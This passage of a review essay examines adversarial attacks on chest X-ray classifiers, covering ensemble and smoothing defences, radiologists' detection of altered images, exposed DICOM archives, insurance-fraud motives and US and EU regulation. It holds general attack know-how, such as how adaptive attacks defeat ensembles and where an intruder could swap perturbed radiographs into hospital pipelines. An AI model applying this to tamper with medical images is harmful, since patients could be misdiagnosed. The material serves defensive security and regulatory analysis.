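An attacker can shift a single classifier's score by 1.07. To attack all five at once, the attacker still has to choose one direction for each pixel, and the harmful direction often differs between classifiers. This reduces the shift to about 0.40 per classifier, too small to cause a false diagnosis. But a majority vote is wrong whenever three classifiers are wrong, and an attacker who ignores the other two can shift each of the three scores by about 0.54, which is just enough. Averaging the five scores instead of counting votes would protect this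 patient, because no perturbation of this size can move the average by more than about 0.40.

Real networks trained on the same radiographs won't have unrelated weights. If all the signs agree, the attacker gets the full 1.07 against every member.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked each combination as a whole, using small images. One combination classified handwritten digits using a general classifier and 20 specialists, each of which handled only some of the digits. For each image, the attacker picked a wrong digit at random and added up the losses of all the members that could output it. The attack succeeded on every image, and all of those members voted for the chosen digit. The average perturbation had an ℓ2 length of 2.50, 81% more than a single classifier required.

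He and colleagues also combined three detectors of attacked images for a CIFAR-10 classifier and flagged an image if any detector did. Perturbations that fooled the classifier alone had an average ℓ2 length of 0.11, compared with 0.18 for those that also evaded all three detectors. The increase was small partly because perturbations designed to evade one detector often worked against another. Those designed to evade either of two neural-network detectors also evaded the third, which used a different method, more than 90% of the time. Perturbations designed to evade the third detector evaded the neural-network detectors only about 20% of the time.

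These ensembles therefore raised the required perturbation by 60% to 80%, a real but small gain. Ma and colleagues' undefended chest models failed under PGD at a stated budget of 0.3 grey levels, and an 80% increase would raise that to only about 0.5.

Later designers tried to make the members disagree more. Pang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), trained them to give different probabilities to the wrong answers, reasoning that perturbations would then transfer less. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked this and two other ensemble defences on CIFAR-10:

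| Defence | How the members differ | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity training | They give different probabilities to the wrong classes | 48.4% at ε = 0.01 | 0% at ε = 0.01 |
| Error-correcting codes | Each learns a different yes-or-no grouping of the classes | 57% at ε = 0.031 | Under 5% at ε = 0.031 |
| Mixed precision | They store numbers with different precision | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 |

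Most of the apparent robustness of diversity training came from attacks that stopped too early, as Pang and colleagues had used only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, using 250 steps cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per image cut it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, fooled the ensemble on the remaining images.

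The error-correcting ensemble had a numerical fault that hid its gradients. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image uniformly grey, and took their results as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues treated that accuracy figure as proof of gradient masking. To attack the mixed-precision ensemble, they averaged the three members' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD. This isn't the ideal attack on a majority vote, since fooling two of the three members is enough.

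Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they studied, although the designers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. They don't conclude that the underlying ideas are worthless, and some versions may help. But an ensemble's designers can easily miss the attack that breaks it, so a high score in their own adaptive test is only moderately reassuring.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models that receive images through several vision encoders, the networks that turn an image into numbers for the language model. The least robust encoder limited the robustness of the whole system. A majority vote of five should tolerate one weak member better, because that member has only one vote, whereas an error in any encoder's output can affect the language model's answer. So the result may not justify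 choosing stronger members over more varied ones in a voting ensemble.

### Ensembles tested on chest X-rays

*Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification* (Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar, 2022) describes the best-documented ensemble defence for chest radiographs, which is built from a single vision transformer. The transformer processes an image in 12 successive blocks and normally classifies it from the output of the last one. Almalik and colleagues found that perturbations change the later blocks' outputs much more than the earlier ones', so they added a small classifier after each of the first five blocks. These five classifiers vote together with the final one.

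They tested SEViT on 7,000 radiographs labelled normal or tuberculosis, with 10% held out for testing. The grey-box attacker had full access to the transformer but no knowledge of the added classifiers. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the transformer's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 47.8%. SEViT scored 94.6% on clean images and 93.6% on the attacked ones. Voting lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points on the radiographs, but by 12 points on retinal photographs.

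Imam, Almakky and colleagues (2023) used the same radiographs in *SEDA* to develop a lighter version of SEViT. They replaced SEViT's added classifiers with small convolutional networks and trained them on both clean and attacked images. Then they trained a single compact network, SEDA, to imitate the ensemble's probabilities. The table combines results from both papers at ε = 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 7.7 grey levels. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

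| System | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer alone | 96.4% | 55.7% | 32.6% | 23.8% |
| SEViT with three added classifiers | 95.4% | 84.6% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| SEViT with four added classifiers, chosen at random from five | 95.3% | 89.3% | 88.3% | 87.3% |
| SEDA | 94.9% | 89.9% | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| Undefended copy of the transformer | 84.6% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 83.8% |

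The last row comes from a separate experiment on model theft. Imam and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to copy the undefended transformer's answers, as a thief with access only to its outputs might. The copy had no defence, yet it lost at most two percentage points under attack. An ordinary network would be very unlikely to withstand a direct white-box attack of this size, so the researchers probably computed the attacked images on the transformer and reused them for every system.

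If so, the high scores show mainly that these perturbations transfer poorly to other classifiers. SEViT's attacker targeted only one of the four to six voters, and the others outvoted that one. With one added classifier, the attacked voter had half the votes, and accuracy under AutoPGD was 60.1%.

An attacker who knew about SEViT could average the losses of all its classifiers. Almalik and colleagues suggest that choosing the voters at random for each image should help against this. However, the attacker can average gradients over random choices of voters, which works just as it does for random flips. Almalik and colleagues leave the full white-box test to future work, and Imam and colleagues didn't run one either.

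SEViT can also flag an image as attacked when its classifiers disagree. On images that had fooled the transformer, this detection method had an average AUROC of 0.93 across four kinds of iterative attack. An attacker who fooled all the classifiers at once would remove most of the disagreement.

Two papers on "hybrid ensembles" address only detecting attacks. Both combine a convolutional network with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. The trees use summary statistics, such as how much fine detail the image contains, instead of raw pixels. Both systems label an image "clean" or "attacked" instead of diagnosing it, so they have no diagnostic accuracy on clean or attacked images to compare with SEViT's.

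- *A Hybrid Ensemble Approach for Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, a preprint from 2025, used 12,677 X-ray images. At ε = 0.02, the ensemble classified 97.4% of images correctly as clean or attacked and missed 15 attacked ones, compared with 38 for the random forest alone. The abstract mentions no attack on the ensemble itself.
- Chahid, Chahid and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations*, drew on a collection of 14,410 radiographs that isn't limited to the chest. They ran 40 steps of PGD against the convolutional network only. At ε = 0.006, about 1.5 grey levels, the ensemble had an accuracy of 83.8% and an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.901 for the convolutional network alone.

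Chahid and colleagues argue that random forests resist gradient attacks because they have no gradient to follow. That stops the simplest attack, but an attacker can train a differentiable imitation of the forest or search using only the forest's outputs. They acknowledge that an adaptive attack is possible and plan to study whether an attacker can preserve the statistics that the forest relies on. Their test set was half clean and half attacked. In a hospital, where almost every radiograph is clean, most of the detector's alarms would be false.

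An ensemble can also combine a radiograph with text. *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* reports that a model using both stayed highly accurate under moderate FGSM perturbations of the image, while ensemble and early-fusion versions lost much of their accuracy under large ones. The text in the paper's examples includes the radiologist's impression, such as "No acute pulmonary disease", so a model may stay accurate by using the text even when the attack severely impairs its classification of the image.

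### Ensembles with a certificate

An ensemble can also serve as the base classifier in randomised smoothing. The software adds noise to the image, averages the members' scores on each noisy copy, and counts the answers across copies as usual. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) showed that this enlarges the certified radius.

The benefit comes from steadier answers. Adding noise makes the gap between the leading class's score and the runner-up's vary from copy to copy. Averaging k models multiplies the variance of that gap by

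(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k,

where ζ is the correlation between the models' responses to the noise. For networks that differed only in their random starting point, Horváth and colleagues estimated ζ at about 0.82. Ten models therefore reduce the variance to 84% of its original value, and no number of models can reduce it below 82%. If the gap follows a bell curve and its average stays the same, ten models lengthen the radius by about 9%. Averaging also evens out differences that arise in training, which were almost uncorrelated between the models and so shrink much faster.

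Horváth and colleagues report that ensembles of 3 to 10 models raised the average certified radius by up to 21% over their best single member on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The largest gain came from ten networks with ordinary noise training on CIFAR-10, where the average radius rose from 0.535 to 0.648 and certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 rose from 22.0% to 29.8%. Better-trained networks gained less. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, ten networks that had also trained on attacks against the smoothed classifier improved by 3%, from 0.707 to 0.730. On ImageNet, three networks improved the average radius by 5% to 11%, depending on the training method.

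Ten models need ten times as many runs. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) proposes a single network with several output branches to avoid this. Horváth and colleagues reduce the computation in two other ways. If the developer needs only a yes-or-no answer at a fixed radius, the software can stop sampling once the result is clear. It can also skip the remaining models when the first few agree on a noisy copy. Together, these shortcuts made certification 10 to 67 times faster for ten networks on CIFAR-10, so certifying the ensemble could take less time than certifying one network by the standard procedure. Three to five models provided most of the improvement in radius.

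*CEAR* also applies smoothing to an ensemble, training each member with a different amount of noise. It reports higher average certified accuracy than earlier methods on handwritten digits and two sets of small photographs. Part of the design deliberately obscures the gradients, but the certificate doesn't depend on that.

No one appears to have published a smoothed model ensemble for chest radiographs. In October 2026, Fillioux and colleagues wrote that researchers had only begun to explore certified robustness in medical imaging. They cite the segmentation study by Laousy and colleagues and the prompt-based method of Hussein and colleagues, both of which smooth one model at a time.

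The experiment would be straightforward, but the gain would probably be small. Even a 21% increase would raise the certified radius in the earlier radiograph example from 1.16 to 1.40. The larger radius would cover a change of 1.6 grey levels to every pixel instead of 1.3, while the fast gradient attack uses 5.5.

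## Observation: readers, hospitals and ordinary image faults

Smoothing, ensembles and the other defences work inside the software. In a hospital, an attacker also has to gain access to the image, and a radiologist usually looks at it. Reader studies, internet scans and decoy servers give some idea of how much protection limited access and human review add. They are relevant to how often a vulnerable classifier would lead to a wrong diagnosis, but they can't replace attack experiments.

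### Whether radiologists notice altered images

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues trained an image generator to add cancerous tissue to normal mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones. The altered images changed a breast cancer classifier's classification in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally got right (69.1%). Removing cancerous tissue changed the result much more often (42 of 44 cases) than adding it (209 of 319).

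Five breast radiologists looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and marked each as real, not real or unsure. They then studied 100 altered images side by side with the originals and repeated the task on 440 new images.

| Reader's experience | Altered images recognised | Real images recognised | Overall accuracy | Overall accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 61% | 58% |
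| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 58% | 57% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 67% | 75% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 53% | 46% |

The main result, that readers recognised 29% to 71% of the altered images, doesn't count false alarms, where a reader judged a real image to be altered. The least experienced reader did little better than chance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training helped the other four with little or no downside, but overall accuracy improved for only one of them. After training, the reader with 13 years' experience recognised more of the altered images (65%, up from 51%) but fewer of the real ones (49%, down from 65%), and so seems to have become more suspicious of all images rather than better at telling them apart.

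Newer X-ray studies use images generated entirely by AI. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists judge 320 real chest radiographs and 1,280 synthetic ones from two general-purpose models. The radiologists recognised 45.0% of the synthetic images and mistook 7.6% of the real ones for synthetic. They recognised only 34.0% of the synthetic images made by adding disease to a real, normal radiograph.

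These readers knew they were looking for fakes, unlike a radiologist on an ordinary shift. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study by Tordjman and colleagues that tested both situations with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed AI-generated images before they knew the study's purpose. Once they knew, they told real images from synthetic ones with a mean accuracy of 75%. On a separate set of chest radiographs, individual accuracy ranged from 62% to 78%.

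Generated images can change the anatomy, whereas a gradient attack only adds faint noise. There is much less evidence on whether doctors notice this noise. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* reports a test in which one blinded doctor looked at three tiles from tissue slides. For attacks on a ResNet, the doctor could see the noise from about ε = 0.19, but ε = 0.0015 was enough to cut the network's AUROC from 0.960 to 0.429. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.19 is 48 grey levels, far above the 2.5 that Bortsova's group could see in chest radiographs when they had the originals beside them. The busy texture of stained tissue probably hides noise well. Nobody in these studies measured how well radiologists spot such noise without the original for comparison.

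### When the software gives the wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues argue that a radiologist may catch a noise attack without seeing the noise, because the anatomy hasn't changed and the software's wrong answer won't match what the radiologist sees. This works only if radiologists trust their own reading over the software's.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested this on chest radiographs. Six radiologists read the same 90 images on four occasions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results they believed came from AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong. The researchers excluded one radiologist from the analysis for doubting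 the cover story. The figures below cover only the 12 cases with wrong results.

| Condition | Cancers missed (4 cases) | False alarms (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Wrong AI result, saved in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Wrong AI result, deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Wrong AI result, saved, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The estimates for missed cancers are imprecise because they rest on only 20 readings per condition (five readers and four cases). The 95% confidence interval around 33.0%, for example, runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. It is clear enough that wrong answers from the software made radiologists miss cancers they would otherwise have found, but they still caught 67% to 79% of the cancers. Human review would therefore stop most attacks of this kind, though far from all.

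The effect can be much larger. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The readers chose a category on a standard scale of suspicion, which a suggestion can shift more easily than a yes-or-no decision about follow-up.

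Warning clinicians that an AI system is unreliable may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians reading chest radiographs followed wrong AI advice even after such a warning. But a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, also describes "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject what the software tells them. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of a chest X-ray tool in clinical use, the AI alone reported 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists did with its help. Radiologists who are used to overruling false alarms may also overrule those caused by an attacker. I expect attacks that hide disease to be more dangerous, because they leave radiologists no reported finding to question.

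Human review also has to come in time. Hospitals use some of these programs to sort the worklist, so an attack that removes a pneumothorax from the urgent cases could delay the reading by hours, even if the radiologist then diagnoses it correctly.

### Where an attacker could alter a radiograph

A radiograph travels from the X-ray machine to a central archive, and from there to radiologists' workstations and diagnostic software. Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, a report from the security company TrendAI, describe this route. The machines communicate through DICOM, the international standard for medical images, which defines both the file format and the network protocol. An attacker could step in at several points:

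| Where the change happens | What the attacker needs | What would stop or reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the detector | Physical access to the machine or patient | Someone noticing a foreign object in the image |
| On the way to the archive | A position on the hospital network | Encryption, or a signature made at capture |
| In the archive | A way into the server, or a staff account | Access control for outsiders, a signature for staff as well |
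| After the software has shrunk the image | Control of the computer that runs the classifier | Protection of that computer |

Most laboratory attacks correspond to the last row, because they change the network's input directly. But an attacker who controls the computer running the network could rewrite the diagnosis instead. The image archive is a more plausible target, and many archives are poorly protected.

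In January 2026, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues scanned the internet for DICOM services and found 3,979 after removing decoys and other false hits (*Is That Really My X-Ray?*, 2026). All lacked encryption and accepted connections without authentication, and 1,551 had known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit remotely. About half showed no sign of maintenance over five months. Huq and Alves found a similar number, 3,627, in late 2025, and only five of those used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic.

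DICOM servers can refuse callers that don't give an expected name, called an AE title. This offers little protection, since the names travel unencrypted and anyone can copy them. A connected caller can usually search for records, download them or upload new ones. Yaben and colleagues warn that an attacker could upload falsified images. For ethical reasons, they tested only whether each server accepted a connection and answered a simple check, so their count doesn't show how many servers would accept a false image or how many pass images on to a diagnostic program.

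To carry out an adversarial attack through the archive, an intruder has to fetch the right patient's image, compute the perturbation and replace the original with the altered version before the classifier reads it. If the classifier runs as soon as an image arrives, the intruder may have very little time.

Decoy servers give some idea of what intruders do. In *DICOMHawk*, Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues (2026) describe decoy imaging servers that ran for 424 days and recorded 67 attacks related to medical systems, from 15 internet addresses. During an 86-day comparison with an older decoy, the new servers logged four connection checks and five searches for records, but no uploads, although they accepted them. These intruders seem to have been looking for data. However, a few decoys can't represent all hospitals, and a skilled attacker may recognise a decoy and leave.

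Encryption, passwords and a separate network for imaging equipment would keep out most outsiders, but would do much less against staff with a legitimate reason to handle the images. To help detect tampering by such staff, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), suggest storing a hash of each image when the machine captures it. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and changing even one pixel changes the code. Investigators could compare the stored hash with that of the image the classifier received.

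A plain hash works only if the attacker can't replace it too. A cryptographic signature, which RSNA lists among the recommended safeguards, prevents this by using a secret key that the attacker doesn't have. The software would have to check the signature before it shrinks or compresses the image, because those steps also change the pixels. A signature can't detect a change made before the image is captured. Finlayson and colleagues (2018) give the example of an eye doctor who sticks an adversarial patch on the camera lens. The equivalent for a chest X-ray would be an object in the beam, which a radiologist could probably see.

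### Motives and simpler crimes

The 2019 article by Finlayson and colleagues is mostly about money. They put medical fraud at $250 billion and describe "upcoding", in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than the one the patient received. Insurers already use machine learning to check claims, and some have begun to ask for images as proof. Finlayson and colleagues expect an arms race to follow:

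1. An insurer pays for a procedure only if a classifier finds the disease in the patient's image.
2. A dishonest provider sends in an image of someone who really has the disease.
3. The insurer starts checking that the image belongs to the right patient.
4. The provider sends the right patient's image with an adversarial perturbation added.

Their example is the removal of a mole, but the 2018 paper extends the idea to chest X-rays, where a positive finding can justify a CT scan or biopsy. It also describes hypothetical cases in which a drug company alters chest scans so that tumours seem to shrink during a trial, and an insurer alters mildly positive eye images to avoid paying for surgery.

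Anyone with this much access usually has simpler options than a gradient attack. An intruder who wants to harm a patient could swap two patients' images or delete one. An intruder who wants money could use ransomware, which forced hospitals to cancel procedures and divert ambulances in 2024, according to Yaben and colleagues. A dishonest provider can upcode without touching an image.

This objection seems right for outside intruders but is weaker for fraud, because a perturbation has an advantage once an insurer checks images automatically. Finlayson and colleagues point out that X-rays can identify a person almost as well as fingerprints, so software could catch a swapped image, whereas a perturbed image would still match the patient. A provider could also alter only borderline cases, where a human reviewer would struggle to prove that the diagnosis was wrong. The motive therefore depends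 largely on whether payment or drug approval depends on a classifier's output. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues described that reliance on classifiers as a future development.

### Incidents and deployed products

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. That statement is now more than seven years old, and it was weak evidence of safety even then, because a successful attack looks like one of the many ordinary mistakes that chest X-ray software makes. Without a hash or signature created when the image was captured, a hospital would have little reason to suspect tampering and no easy way to prove it.

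There is also little evidence on commercial products. The earlier attack experiments mostly used research models, and the one commercial model among them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is not a medical device. The reader studies by Bernstein's and Dratsch's groups used simulated AI rather than commercial products. *Navigating the Spectrum* compared the findings of a tool in clinical use with radiologists' findings, but did not test the tool under attack.

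### Ordinary faults

Patient movement, varying exposure and file compression can all degrade X-ray images. When Gabriel and Yusuf compare their perturbation with these natural artefacts, they conflate the claim that a small artefact does as much harm as an attack of the same size with the claim that ordinary faults can cause serious errors.

The first claim is almost certainly false, as Bortsova's shuffled perturbations suggest. Finlayson and colleagues write that adversarial noise has a "near-zero probability of occurring by chance". In the earlier linear example, random signs with ε = 0.0214 have a less than 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of causing a false diagnosis for the healthy patient.

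The second claim is more plausible, because real faults are often large and affect many pixels in the same way. Suppose that 60% of the linear classifier's weights are positive. Overexposure that brightens the whole image by 0.05, about 13 grey levels, then raises the score by 0.05 × 0.2 × 50.176, or 0.50, which is just enough for the classifier to misdiagnose the same patient. An attacker could cause the same error with a change one-fifth as large, 2.5 grey levels. Software that adjusts each image to a standard average brightness would remove this fault.

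Zhang and colleagues measured how ordinary image faults affect two networks that sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes. The table gives probabilistic robustness, the share of correct answers under each type of random corruption. ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of clean images correctly.

| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
| Defocus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
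| Brightness (two settings) | 62.84% and 76.83% | 67.91% and 77.03% |
| Colour saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |

These drops are large, even though no attacker chose the corruptions. But the images are pathology slides, so the results don't carry over directly to radiographs. Motion blur and brightness changes have obvious counterparts in chest X-rays, but colour saturation doesn't apply to greyscale images. Zhang and colleagues also don't state how strong each corruption was, so the 40.20% figure could come from a slight tremor or from corruption so severe that no pathologist would accept the image.

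The figures also apply only to images that already have the fault. If 2% of images had motion blur this damaging, ResNet-18's overall accuracy would fall by only about one percentage point, but an attacker can choose which patients to affect.

Asgari Taghanaki's blur attack and Pal's JPEG defence offer only indirect evidence about routine image faults in chest radiographs. Neither experiment measures the probability that such a fault will cause a misdiagnosis or tests a change of scanner.

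A better test would compare the software with radiologists on the same degraded images. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* describes such a design for mammography. Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams, and each exam was blurred to a different degree for each reader. On chest radiographs, the same design could separate images too poor for anyone to read, which a hospital should retake, from images a radiologist can still read but the classifier gets wrong.

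## Official requirements and a test protocol

No rule now in force in the United States or the European Union specifically requires manufacturers to test chest X-ray classifiers on adversarial images. US law requires cybersecurity in general terms, and official advice lets manufacturers choose the attack, the perturbation size and the pass mark. EU law names adversarial examples, but that provision won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

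### The United States

The binding requirements are in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which doesn't mention adversarial examples. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Almost any program that receives radiographs over a hospital network qualifies. To sell one, a manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, list the software's components, and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity.

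The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives advice on meeting these duties in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which is final but not binding. Parts of it apply well to adversarial attacks. The guidance recommends that manufacturers assume an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter the data on it. They should judge a weakness by how easily someone could exploit it, because past incidents are a poor guide to how likely an attack is. They should also verify that nobody has modified incoming data in transit or in storage.

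The recommended tests are less suited to adversarial perturbations. They include penetration testing, in which experts try to break into the product, and fuzz testing, which feeds it random or malformed input to see whether it malfunctions. Fuzz testing is unlikely to find an adversarial radiograph, because the file is well formed, its pixel values are ordinary, and random changes rarely shift an image in a direction that causes a classification error. A penetration tester could run a gradient attack, but the list of tests doesn't include one.

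The FDA accepts shorter cybersecurity documentation for an update that changes an algorithm but keeps the software's architecture, structure and connectivity the same, because it considers such a change unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Retraining a classifier on new images seems to fit that description, but it changes the gradients and can make the classifier easier or harder to attack.

A second document, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), deals with AI directly. It describes "model evasion", in which attackers craft or modify inputs to cause wrong classifications. Manufacturers should explain how their security tests address the model's risks, and those tests should include at least fuzz and penetration testing. The FDA suggests adversarial training and strict input checks against evasion, and asks manufacturers to explain how they handle any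 loss of accuracy. The document does not specify an attack, a value of ε or a minimum robust accuracy.

That document is still a draft, marked as not for implementation. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

The FDA could already require an adversarial test for a particular device. Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If a new device has a security risk that the older one didn't, the FDA may ask for more performance data and can refuse the application if the data are inadequate. The guidance's example is an alarm system that lacks encryption, but the same reasoning could apply to a classifier that fails under small perturbations.

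### The European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. Neither article sets a test method or a pass mark, and the meaning of "appropriate" is largely open to interpretation.

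Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) says that AI-enabled medical devices remain in the high-risk group. The original text of the EU AI Act would have applied most high-risk rules from August 2026, and those for products such as medical devices a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates, and the law firm CMS gives the new date for medical devices as 2 August 2028. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the rules were postponed because the technical standards and official guidelines that companies need aren't ready.

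A product that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The committees that write these standards could therefore choose the adversarial test for chest X-ray software, if they choose one at all.

Two things could weaken Article 15 further. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period under which systems already on the market when the rules start to apply have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A classifier launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 15. Taylor Wessing notes that the European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to make medical device law the primary framework for these products. If this is adopted, Article 15 may never apply to them directly.

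Until then, manufacturers must comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation. It requires them to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, but doesn't mention adversarial examples.

### Voluntary guidance and low-resource health systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks last revised in 2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and classes adversarial examples as "evasion" attacks. It also discusses adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as defences, and their limits. A manufacturer can use it to describe an attacker in standard terms, but it is voluntary and contains no test to pass.

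The World Health Organization's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) is advice for countries at every income level. It includes cybersecurity among the risks that developers should manage throughout a product's life, but sets no minimum for accuracy under attack.

Gabriel and Yusuf write that no framework requires adversarial testing before clinical AI is deployed in Nigeria or most of sub-Saharan Africa. They contrast this with the EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which they say classify medical AI as high-stakes and require rigorous documentation. But the NIST framework is voluntary and doesn't sort uses into risk classes, and the EU AI Act's rules don't yet apply to medical devices. Nigeria is less far behind on adversarial testing than the comparison suggests, mainly because other countries haven't made much progress either.

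Countries with small regulatory agencies often rely on decisions by larger agencies. A health ministry that accepts a US or EU approval may assume that someone has tested the software against attack, but the approval is not evidence of such testing.

### A published map and risk-weighted errors

Gabriel and Yusuf propose that every clinical AI system should have a published "Adversarial Robustness Map" showing where it fails before it goes into use. The idea is good, because buyers could compare how quickly products get worse as perturbations grow. Publication would also give attackers little help, since the map shows how large a perturbation has to be but not what it looks like.

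Their own example shows why the map needs a standard format. It covers one attack on one model, and it gives the accuracy on unattacked images as 89.3% with a confidence interval from 89.3% to 89.3%, although with 150 images the interval should be about 83% to 93%. A company could publish a similar map using a weak attack it chose itself, which would make the product look safer than it is.

Ghamizi and colleagues recommend that researchers define a realistic attacker precisely, explain how the attacker's substitute model relates to the target model, choose a metric that suits the task, and consider the consequences of each error. For example, confusing two diseases does less harm when both need the same treatment.

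To put a number on this, they define a RISK score from the table behind their improbable-label attack, which gives high values to pairs of findings that seldom occur together. Write y\* for the classifier's most probable finding before the attack, pⱼ for the probability of finding j afterwards, and C for the table. Then

RISK = Σ pⱼ C(y\*, j).

A high score means the attack pushed the classifier towards findings that rarely accompany the original one. Under attacks designed to do this, the model trained on ChestX-ray14 had the lowest scores (0.17 to 0.18) and the PadChest model had the highest (0.27 to 0.28).

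The score measures how unusual a prediction is rather than how harmful it is. If an attack hides a pneumothorax by pushing all the probabilities to zero, RISK is also zero, the best possible result. Rare findings also get high values because they seldom occur with anything else. Asking clinicians to weight each error by its likely consequences would be better. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 attacked images. One confuses findings that lead to the same follow-up, an error clinicians give a weight of 1, while the other misses pneumothoraces, an error they give a weight of 20. Both classifiers have a robust accuracy of 90%, but their weighted totals are 100 and 2,000. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the report should also list the errors.

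### Whether white-box tests should decide approval

One argument against making approval depend on white-box tests is that, as Ghamizi and colleagues argue, few real attackers would have access to a hospital's model, and those who did would usually have simpler options. Money spent on testing against gradient attacks might protect more patients if it went to encryption, access control and testing with poor-quality images.

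If the rule pushes manufacturers into adversarial training, it can also harm ordinary patients. Suppose the training lowers sensitivity on unaltered radiographs by one percentage point and raises it by 50 points on attacked ones. It then prevents more missed diagnoses than it causes only if attackers alter at least 2% of the radiographs of patients with the disease, which is unlikely at any hospital.

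A fixed test might also be unsuitable for some products. RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* reports that two US device makers' associations criticised the FDA's draft as a one-size-fits-all approach that neglects simpler systems. They were criticising the draft in general, but the same objection would apply to a single robustness test. A pass mark also rewards products that only look robust because they hide their gradients.

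These are good arguments against a universal pass mark, but weaker ones against the test itself. The manufacturer already has the weights, so it can easily run a white-box test. The test also covers attackers who start with less knowledge but learn more later, for example by finding that the product uses a public network. The FDA warns that once a tester can exploit a weakness, attackers are increasingly likely to be able to do so over the device's life. Black-box results can therefore go out of date while the device is still in use.

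A poor result doesn't force anyone to retrain the model either. A regulator could instead require signed images, or require a radiologist to read the image before anyone acts on the software's answer. The 2% calculation is an argument against compulsory adversarial training, but performance may drop by much less than one point when there is plenty of training data.

The best compromise is probably to require white-box results in every application, but to set a pass mark only for software whose errors would go largely unchecked. That would include software that reports without a human reader, delays urgent cases, or decides whether an insurer pays.

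### The protocol

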